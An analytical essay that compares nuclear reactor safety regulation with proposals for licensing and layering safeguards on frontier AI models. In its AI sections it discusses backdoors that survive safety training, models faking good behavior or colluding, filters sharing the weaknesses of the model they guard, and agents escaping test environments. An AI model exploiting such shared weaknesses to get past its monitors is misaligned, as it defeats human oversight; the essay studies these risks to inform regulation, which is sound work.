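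### Browns Ferry and Fukushima

On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant were sealing a hole in a wall after running new cables through it. On one side was the cable spreading room, where wiring for two reactors came together below their shared control room. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on that side. According to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), the workers held a candle to a temporary seal to check for moving air. The flame ignited the polyurethane foam in the seal, and the fire spread along the cables.

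The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of the other by burning the cables that powered and controlled the pumps and their backups (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). The plant could have survived the loss of any one pump, but a fire started by a single candle disabled nearly all of them. The operators kept the fuel covered with water with pumps not designed for emergencies.

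The NRC appointed a review group under Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who had dismissed General Electric's estimate for failed shutdowns. The group's report, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), said that many things now seemed evident that had not been evident when the AEC reviewed the plant. The group still supported defense in depth. It argued that no layer could be perfect, because people make mistakes and equipment breaks, but that having many layers provided safety anyway. That argument works only if one fire does not destroy the layers together, so the NRC's 1980 fire rules gave plants several options for protecting redundant cables. One was a wall able to resist fire for three hours. Another was a gap of more than 20 feet with nothing flammable in it, combined with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers.

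At Fukushima Daiichi, flooding was the shared cause of the failures. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site, and only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators kept supplying power.

Most of the diesel generators were in basements that flooded. Two others had a diverse design, cooled by air instead of seawater, and were in a separate building above the flood. Both survived, but they were useless because the switchboards that distributed their power were underwater. The one generator that kept working was also air-cooled, but its switchboard stayed dry, so it could keep two reactors at the site safe while three others melted down.

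The disaster weakened the later levels of defense too. Crews had to open vents by hand in the dark, in some places under dangerous radiation. The regional emergency center, five kilometers from the plant, lost power and most of its communications, and rising radiation eventually forced its staff to leave. An analyst who multiplied the failure probabilities of the five levels would have missed that one earthquake and its tsunami could damage all of them.

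The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), written for small modular reactors, reaches much the same conclusion as the Browns Ferry reviewers did: defence in depth remains valid, but plants need more independence between its levels. Several small reactors on one site may share a control room or a pool, and the same flood can hit them all, so a safety limit based on an accident in a single reactor could be far too lenient.

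Reactor safety barriers therefore came close to failing independently in ordinary breakdowns, which are frequent enough for engineers to study and reduce. The barriers were much less independent in fires and floods. Engineers learned how much less mainly from fires and floods in which several barriers failed at once.

### What the layers around an AI model share

AI developers have adopted the term "defense in depth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind invokes it as a way to prevent misuse.

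A developer typically combines five layers of safety measures. It trains the model to behave well and refuse harmful requests, filters what users send and what the model returns, monitors for suspicious activity that the filters missed, and limits which files, accounts and programs the model can use. If all of these fail, an incident team can suspend users, repair the fault or withdraw the model. These layers resemble the reactor levels, with training as prevention and the incident team as emergency response, but the AI layers have a lot in common with each other.

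Filters and monitors are often AI models themselves, and a developer may build them from the same base model as the system they check. A disguised request that gets past the main model may then get past the filter for the same reason. The same employees may also decide what counts as dangerous when they write the training examples, the filter's instructions and the tests. If they overlook a type of attack, every layer may miss it.

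The outer layers usually run on the same company's computers. An intruder with an administrator's password might be able to switch off the filters, the monitoring and the access limits together, much as the fire at Browns Ferry disabled pumps it never touched. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on another computer without any of those layers. Only the training remains, and further training can often remove its effects cheaply. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up the outer layers deliberately, though whoever runs the model can add new ones.

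Attackers also make the layers less independent, because they can keep rewording a request until it passes all of them. Incident response depends on having enough time. The IAEA counts on most reactor accidents developing slowly enough for staff to diagnose the problem and restore what has failed. An AI agent can delete files or send out stolen data in seconds, so an incident team may only be able to limit further damage.

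A sufficiently capable AI system could itself be the shared cause of failure, by finding ways past several layers at once.

### Dung and Mai's comparison of training techniques

Dung and Mai examine overlap within the first of these layers. They selected seven techniques for making a model safe through its training or design:

- human feedback, in which people score the model's answers;
- AI feedback, in which another model does the scoring by written principles;
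- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds the patterns of internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty, and changes them;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

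They then chose seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Using published research and their own reasoning, they judged whether each condition threatened each technique. Their summary table gives these results:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |
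| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| The model learns early to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behavior in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
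| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training for good behavior generalizes in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three cheapest techniques to add to current models, but they fail under almost the same conditions. Using all three is somewhat like backing up a reactor with three identical diesel generators. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but would be expensive, and nobody has used either to build a leading model. Debate and representation engineering complement each other best because, according to the table, only dangerous generalization threatens both. However, researchers do not yet know whether debate works in practice or whether developers can combine the two.

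Dung and Mai also cite an experiment that resembles an actual common-cause failure. Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor, a hidden habit of misbehaving when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They then applied training on human feedback, training on examples of good behavior, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behavior. Even together, these techniques could fail to remove the backdoor.

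Training may resemble a reactor's pressure vessel more than a set of pumps. A plant can install pumps side by side, and each works whatever happens to the others. But every round of training changes the same weights, so a later round can undo an earlier one. For example, training a well-behaved model on insecure code can make it behave badly in general. Combining several training techniques is therefore much like taking several precautions when making one vessel. Such precautions are worth taking, but reactor engineers don't count them as separate lines of defense.

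Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it can't show how likely the techniques are to fail together. A mark in their table means that a condition might defeat a technique, not that it always would, and they don't estimate how often the conditions will occur. Some of their judgments are also unsettled. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

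Their choice of conditions probably makes the overlap look larger than it is. They concentrated on conditions that could affect many techniques and left out narrow ones, such as the possibility that falsehoods are as easy to argue for as truths, which would mainly hurt debate. They also left out monitoring, testing and outside controls, which they consider promising additions because these differ so much from training. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a filter or an access limit would fail along with the training.

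Reactor analysts begin by grouping machines that share a design, a maintenance crew or an environment, then count how often machines in a group fail together. AI developers could do the same for some of their safety layers. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 attacks to a model without its filter, and the same attacks to the filter alone. The model complies with 500, and the filter misses 500. If the two were independent, about 25 attacks would get past both. If 200 do, the layers share a serious weakness, and the developer has a rough equivalent of the beta factor. The result would hold only for attacks like those in the test.

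### Whether partly dependent layers are worth having

A common reply is that layers reduce risk even when they are partly dependent. In the diesel example, with 5 percent of failures shared, a second diesel still makes a total loss of emergency power 13 times less likely, compared with 33 times if the diesels failed independently.

The same holds for AI, where the layers are much weaker. Suppose that training, a filter and a monitor each miss one harmful request in ten, and that a fifth of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three. About one harmful request in 49 then gets through. That is 20 times worse than the one in 1,000 that independence would give, but five times better than a single layer. Cutting successful attempts by four-fifths is a large benefit for common harms such as fraud. But one in 49 is far too high a rate for a catastrophe that must not happen even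 once, especially if an attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

So the reply gives a good reason to have several layers, but it does little to support a safety claim that depends on multiplying their failure rates. A developer can also lose the benefit of an extra layer by relaxing the others because of it. General Electric proposed something similar in the 1960s, when it wanted to design the containment on the assumption that emergency cooling would work. The IAEA's principle that having several working safeguards does not justify leaving one out would help prevent this, and it also applies to a company that wants to launch a model before its monitoring is ready.

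Developers should also consider dependence when choosing which layer to add next. If an existing filter misses one attack in ten, adding a second filter that is just as good but shares half its failures with the first would leave about 5 percent of attacks unstopped. Adding a weaker safeguard that misses three attacks in ten, for unrelated reasons, would leave 3 percent. Dung and Mai recommend the same priority for research, arguing that a less reliable technique is often more valuable if it fails in different circumstances.

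Access limits are a good candidate for an independent barrier because they don't rely on a model's judgment. An agent without the password to a database can't easily misuse it, even if a user tricked the agent or its training went wrong. These limits can fail too, as they did when agents escaped their test environments in 2026, but often because of ordinary security mistakes that engineers know how to find and fix.

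Without independent barriers, defense in depth is weaker for AI but not useless, and regulation could reduce the problem. After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC required physical separation between redundant cables. An AI regulator could bar developers from building a filter from the model it guards, prohibit any single password from switching off two layers, and require testers to report how often the same attack defeats both layers.

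## A fixed design that can be licensed

Test results on how often a model and its filter fail together no longer apply once the developer replaces either one. Even a reactor's design is only loosely fixed. Owners replace pumps, rewire control rooms and load new fuel throughout a plant's life, and a rule determines which changes the NRC must approve first.

### From application to operating limits

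Under the older of the two main licensing routes, a company needs one approval to build a reactor and another to run it. It first submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site, the design, the calculated course of each design basis accident and the company's qualifications. NRC staff compare the report with a published review plan, send written questions, redo some of the calculations and publish their findings. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, gives a separate opinion, and the NRC holds a hearing.

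The applicant carries the burden of proof. The NRC may issue a license only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect the public, so an applicant whose evidence is inconclusive does not get a license.

During construction, the company completes the design and applies for an operating license with a final safety analysis report. The company can therefore end up paying for a plant it cannot operate. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent about $6 billion building it, but state and county officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant closed in 1989 without ever selling power commercially. That year the NRC created a second route, the combined license, which approves construction and operation together based on a much more complete design. The owner may load fuel only after the NRC finds that the finished plant meets the acceptance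 criteria listed in the license.

Every operating license caps the reactor's heat output and contains technical specifications, which limit how the owner may run the plant. For example, if one of two emergency diesel generators breaks down, the crew typically has 72 hours to repair it before they must begin shutting the reactor down. The license covers a named company running a specified reactor at one site for a stated purpose.

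### Changes after the license

Under a rule known as 50.59, after its number in the federal regulations, the owner compares each proposed change with the final safety analysis report. It needs a license amendment if the change alters the technical specifications or would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or of an equipment failure, that the report covers;
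- make possible a new type of accident, or an equipment failure with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier such as the cladding;
- replace a calculation method on which the report relied.

Otherwise the owner may go ahead, but must write down its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Under industry guidance that the NRC accepts, an increase in the chance that equipment fails is more than minimal if the chance more than doubles.

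The rule relies on owners to judge their own changes correctly. At the San Onofre plant in California, Southern California Edison installed new steam generators with a somewhat different design, including almost 400 more tubes in each. It asked the NRC to amend some technical specifications but concluded that the design changes needed no approval. In January 2012, after about a year of use, a tube in one of the new generators leaked. The manufacturer's computer program had underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes, which vibrated and wore against each other. Edison permanently closed both reactors in 2013.

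Reactors also change every 18 to 24 months, when operators replace about a third of the fuel, and each new core behaves slightly differently. Since the late 1980s, the NRC has let operators recalculate certain operating limits for each core without a license amendment, as long as they use a method it has already approved. This works because the method predicts how a core will behave before it runs.

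### What an AI license would cover

For a reactor, the licensed object is obvious, but an AI regulator would have to choose one.

The weights are the easiest part to identify. A digital fingerprint calculated from the file changes if anyone alters a single weight, so an inspector could check that a company is running exactly the version it tested. Inspectors can't check a power plant this precisely. But a company can use the same weights to answer questions in a chat window or to control its servers, and the danger depends heavily on the use.

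Licensing the model together with its instructions, filters and tools is closer to licensing a plant. But these additions change far more often than the model's weights, and a developer may sell access to thousands of businesses that attach their own tools. A regulator could not review every combination, so it would have to approve a range of tools and uses.

Approving the training run would resemble issuing a construction permit, and it would let a regulator act before a dangerous model exists. At that stage the regulator could review the security of the computers and the tests planned during training, but not the behavior of the finished model.

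Licensing the company would best accommodate change because the license would cover procedures that outlast any one model. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three specialists for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the problem this would address: "point-in-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements." But good procedures do not show that a particular model is safe. The NRC examines a company's qualifications as well as its plant, and an AI regulator would probably also need two licenses, one for the company and one for a model in a stated range of uses.

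### One model under a reactor-style change rule

Suppose a developer has trained a model and written a safety report on it, with a stated use as a chat assistant without tools. The report analyzes two accidents, in which the model helps someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In tests, one harmful request in 1,000 gets past both the model's training and its filter.

Before releasing the model, the developer's engineers connect it to the company's code and let it run experiments. A reactor-style rule would require approval at this point. A reactor becomes hazardous when its owner loads fuel and starts it up, even if no one buys the electricity. Similarly, an AI agent used inside the company may have more access than any customer will give it. The safety report also doesn't cover this use, because it covers only a chat assistant.

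Next, the developer fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case computer code. No formula can show whether harmful requests now get through more often, so the model must be tested again. If no more than 12 of 10,000 harmful requests get through, the test rules out a doubling of the old rate with 95 percent confidence, and the developer could proceed without approval on that point. If 13 or more get through, the developer would need a larger test or fresh approval. The test would also have to cover new kinds of bad behavior, since training on a narrow task can cause problems on other tasks.

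Then the developer gives the model a web browser, a command line and a payment account. This clearly requires approval even though the model's weights haven't changed, because the model can now directly attack a computer or move money, and the report contains no analysis of either. An instruction to write shorter answers would probably need only a written explanation.

If the number of people using an AI model grows tenfold after release, and harmful requests grow in proportion, ten times as many harmful requests will succeed each year, even if the chance that any one succeeds stays the same. A reactor owner needs a license amendment to raise the plant's output above the licensed cap. An AI license could likewise cap the number of users or agents.

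The main AI bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has its own rule for changes. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and enabling a new kind of fine-tuning. The new tools would very likely count, but the internal use probably would not, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. A developer would have to publish a new report on a substantially modified model by the day it deploys the new version, but would not have to wait for permission.

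Waiting for permission each time would be a heavy burden. The NRC commonly takes about a year to decide on a license amendment, and many AI models would be obsolete by then. The Food and Drug Administration has partly solved this problem for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can describe future changes, and how it will test them, in its original application, and then make those changes without further approval. An AI developer could seek the same treatment for routine fine-tuning. As with reactor fuel, the regulator would approve a method, but the method would consist of tests on the finished model instead of calculations made beforehand.

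### Safety cases

AI's closest equivalent to a reactor's safety analysis report is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear sites, and extended the approach to offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that frontier developers make such a case before deploying a model. It describes four possible arguments: that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the simplest to test, but it becomes harder to make with each generation of models.

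The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that cannot license models, took up the idea in 2024. It worked with outside researchers on templates, including one for arguing that a model gives attackers little help with hacking. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework calls for a safety case review before the company launches a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels, and before some large internal deployments.

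In October 2025, Anthropic published a similar argument about the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage human work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed the argument and agreed. Anthropic had released the model five months before publishing the argument, whereas a reactor owner has to get the regulator to accept its argument before loading fuel.

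The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act includes something like a safety case. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and update the report if they have reason to think the justification no longer holds. The code therefore covers changes to a model as well as its release, but developers do not need the office's agreement before they release it.

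A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although contractors had completed a safety case for it the year before. An official inquiry found the safety case full of errors and blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of flying. AI developers face a similar temptation to assume a new model is safe when earlier models have done no great harm.

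Some critics object to using safety cases to decide how fast AI may advance. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks governments should be able to block models, but that contested judgment calls are inevitable given the current science of risk assessment. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Regulators would then not have to judge a difficult argument about each model. But a cap provides no evidence that any given model is safe, so it could not replace a safety case for that purpose.

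### Who has to prove what

Lifland was answering an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public," according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

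This proposal covers similar stages to reactor licensing, but it is less clear about who bears the burden of proof. The developer has to produce evidence, but the government can block a model if it presents an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the government has to establish that risk first. Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. This waiting period would apply without anyone having to prove anything.

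Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

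Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that this power would be hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not issuing an order. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, and promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws.

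The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, falls between the two. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use by making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, without first going to court. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order." A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding.

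| Regime | Who has to make the case | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor license | The applicant, that the plant is safe enough | The plant does not run |
| Amodei's plan | Apparently the government, that the risk is unacceptable | The model probably runs |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, that a catastrophic risk is imminent | The model runs |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, to a federal court | The model runs |

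The FRONTIER Act includes a reactor-style license, but for evaluators rather than AI developers. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. To get a license, the organization would have to submit a plan that includes its tests and methods, and a Commerce official would have to find every element adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors this arrangement over detailed technical standards in the law because AI capabilities and best practices keep changing. This licensing resembles the NRC's approval of a method for calculating the limits of each new core. But a reactor owner may not run a core that fails the approved calculation, whereas an evaluator could not stop a developer whose precautions it found inadequate. The evaluator would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk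 to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for AI. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous, and tests clear 60 of the safe ones, identify two of the dangerous ones and are inconclusive for the other 38. If developers must prove that their models are safe, the regulator holds back all 38, including 35 safe ones. If the government must prove that models are dangerous, all 38 go ahead, including three dangerous ones. A licensing system is worthwhile if the three dangerous models would do more harm than holding back the 35 safe ones. Better tests would reduce both harms.

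A deadline can shift the burden too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a framework in which a federal evaluator tests each model before release but cannot block it, and developers may release the model if the evaluator misses the deadline. Understaffing would then lead to approval by default, whereas at the NRC it delays reactors.

Reactor regulators also bear some of the burden of proof. Once a plant has a license, a separate rule generally requires the NRC to show that a new safety requirement would bring a substantial benefit that justifies its cost, unless the plant needs it for adequate protection. The FRONTIER Act resembles this stage of reactor regulation, except that the models would not have passed a licensing review first.

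### Whether licensing choked nuclear construction

Opponents of licensing AI often point to what happened to nuclear power. American utilities canceled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered after 1973, and the plants they finished became far more expensive. If licensing was responsible, it may have caused deaths as well as higher costs, because coal plants kept running and their air pollution kills many more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

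Some evidence supports this view. In the 1970s and 1980s, the NRC kept adding requirements while plants were half built, and builders had to tear out and redo finished work. More recently, the reactor company NuScale said it had spent over $500 million preparing to apply for approval of a small reactor design. Getting approval to change a licensed design also causes delays. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, workers installed steel reinforcement for a reactor's foundation that did not match the licensed design, and the owner needed a license amendment before it could pour the concrete.

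But Vogtle is also evidence that licensing does not account for most of the cost. When its owners received the license in 2012, they expected to spend about $14 billion. By the time they finished the second of two reactors in 2024, they had spent more than $30 billion. The overrun was mainly due to incomplete engineering, poor workmanship and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the manufacturer. NuScale had already won approval for its design when its first project collapsed in 2023 because the expected price of the power had risen by more than half.

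In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down the cost of American plants by component. Indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost by 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase. The effects of safety rules are hard to separate from indirect expenses, since a rule that makes builders redo a wall also raises the cost of supervising them. Much slower growth in electricity demand after the 1973 oil crisis also mattered, and utilities canceled coal plants as well as nuclear ones.

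*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) reports that South Korea cut the cost of building reactors while still requiring them to be licensed. Korean companies built similar designs repeatedly, with the same suppliers. Critics doubt the cost figures because the industry supplied them, and in 2012 investigators discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts. Even so, the comparison suggests that changing requirements mid-project does more damage than requiring approval at the start.

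The fees and paperwork would probably hurt AI companies less than reactor companies. The FRONTIER Act would require independent verification only of developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so an application as expensive as NuScale's would cost at most 5 percent of that. Delay would hurt AI companies more, because a model released a year late may have no customers, while a reactor that starts a year late can still run for decades.

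### Which American reforms are final

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025 to speed up reactor licensing. It told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. When that deadline passed, the broadest changes were still proposals:

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Use of evidence from government demonstration reactors | October 22 | Final rule |
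| Narrower reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | November 12 | Direct final rule |
| Guidance on using the demonstration reactor rule | November 23 | In effect, but voluntary |
| A 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing | July | Proposed |
| A wider overhaul of licensing and oversight | September | Proposed |

The October rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It amends two sets of licensing regulations, including Part 53, a newer route for advanced designs. The November rule would confine the advisory committee to novel or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Agencies use direct final rules for changes they expect nobody to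 contest, and usually withdraw them if they get serious objections.

Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thinks the July proposal may be the most consequential in a generation. Congress is considering changes too. Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, reports that a House committee unanimously passed six nuclear bills in September, including one that would let the advisory committee decline to review an application with nothing new in it.

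The measures already in force all leave the burden of proof on the applicant. Under the October rule, a company may reuse test results from a demonstration reactor that the Department of Energy or the military authorized. The company must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer reuse its evidence about an older model for a newer one if the developer lists what has changed and shows why the old results still apply.

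## A small number of identifiable operators

A license restrains only people who apply for one or who would be caught operating without one. Licensing therefore works best when somebody owns the hazard and the regulator can find that owner and make them stop. Power reactors meet all three conditions almost completely. The companies that train the largest AI models also meet them fairly well, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, any number of strangers can own a copy.

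### Who owns the world's reactors

The IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* (2026) counted 415 reactors running in 31 countries in January 2026. Five countries had about two-thirds of them. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* gives 443, mainly because it includes 19 Japanese reactors that the IAEA lists as suspended. The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and 21 parent companies own them, according to NRC figures. Anyone can look up a reactor's owner, location and license number in the NRC's *List of Power Reactor Units*.

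A power reactor is also hard to hide. A large plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest, around 2,000 megawatts, into a river, the sea or the air. It takes years to build, and it needs power lines and regular deliveries of fuel, which only three companies supply to American plants. Someone who steals a plant's drawings still has to spend billions of dollars to build a copy. Small reactors are easier to hide. Syria built one in the desert, probably to make plutonium for weapons, and hid it from international inspectors until Israel bombed it in 2007.

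The NRC can order an owner to shut a reactor down, and the crew can stop the chain reaction in seconds. But someone has to keep cooling the fuel afterwards, so a regulator needs an owner who stays in business. It also needs its government to control the territory where the plant stands. Since Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022, Ukraine's regulator has been unable to enforce its rules at the plant's six reactors, out of 15 in the country.

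### The Price-Anderson insurance pool

In the 1950s, American utilities did not want to build plants that could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the NRC, insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover per accident, when no other American industry had ever obtained more than $15 million. The government promised another $500 million, and the law capped total liability at $560 million.

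The act channels claims to the plant's operator. The operator's policy covers almost anyone who may have contributed to an accident, including the company that made a faulty pump, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. After a severe radioactive release, the insurers and everyone they cover give up most legal defenses. Victims then have to show that the release harmed them, but not that anyone was at fault.

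Since 1975, operators have also had to insure each other. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors:

95 reactors × $158 million ≈ $15 billion

With a 5 percent surcharge and the private insurance, the total comes to just over $16 billion. By 1982, the pool had grown enough to replace the government's guarantee for large reactors. Congress could design the pool this way because it knew who all the operators were, and they could afford to pay. But a pool with few members shrinks noticeably whenever a reactor closes.

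No American accident has been large enough to draw on the pool, so operators have never had to pay for another company's accident. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, well within the private cover. Fukushima caused more than $200 billion in damage, over 12 times what the American pool could pay. Congress has promised to consider further relief if damage exceeds the pool, but victims have no guarantee of full compensation.

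### How insurers priced a risk without data

In an essay on insurance for frontier AI, Aashish Reddy argues that insurers could model reactor risk because designs were relatively stable, physics limited how reactors could fail, and past incidents provided data. AI systems change quickly and fail in ways people don't understand well, and there is no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Reddy concludes that insurers would need standard safety tests and better ways of interpreting what happens inside AI models before they could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

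Reactor insurers were less well informed than this account suggests. The NRC counts about 80 different designs among 94 American reactors. Arceneaux and colleagues, who rely heavily on information from the insurers, report that actuarial assessment is impossible because insurers have had too few losses to learn from. Underwriters instead use judgment to compare reactors by type, size, containment, operating record and location. Size and location usually affect the price most.

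The insurers also adjust the price afterwards. They put about three-quarters of each premium in a reserve for ten years, then refund part of it according to the industry's claims. They returned about 62 percent of the reserves collected from 1957 to 2008. This protects the insurers from charging far too little at the start and operators from overpaying for decades.

Reddy is right that physics helped, since an underwriter can find out how much radioactive material a reactor contains and how many people live nearby. But the liability cap seems to have mattered at least as much, because with it insurers knew the most they could lose. AI insurers could also combine judgment, a cap and refunds, although they would have less to base their judgment on.

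A price set this way gives operators only a weak reason to improve safety. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour has revenue of about $315 million a year, so even a 50 percent discount on the premium would save less than 0.2 percent of that. Inspections by the insurers' engineers, which Reddy also describes, probably influenced operators more than the premium did.

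### Operators who inspect each other

In 1979, after Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, every company authorized to build or run a commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it ever since. INPO now has 22 members. It has a staff of 300 and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Its teams inspect plants, tell managers where they fall short of the best operators, and spread good practices among companies.

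The utilities did this because one company's accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them. After Chernobyl, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). On the disaster's fortieth anniversary, WANO (2026) recalled the lesson that "an event at any one plant affects the entire industry." Reddy adds that American operators also feared having to pay for each other's accidents through the insurance pool, but this was probably a smaller motive, since Three Mile Island never came close to triggering such payments.

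INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it can apply pressure in other ways. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) also cites a case from Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO had repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about problems there. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing its warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the two top executives lost their jobs. The case shows that INPO could bring down a chief executive, but the company had ignored its warnings until the government closed the plant.

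### Who trains the largest AI models

Training a leading model takes at least tens of thousands of specialized chips, so few companies can do it. Lawmakers identify these companies mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train their models. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier et al., *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

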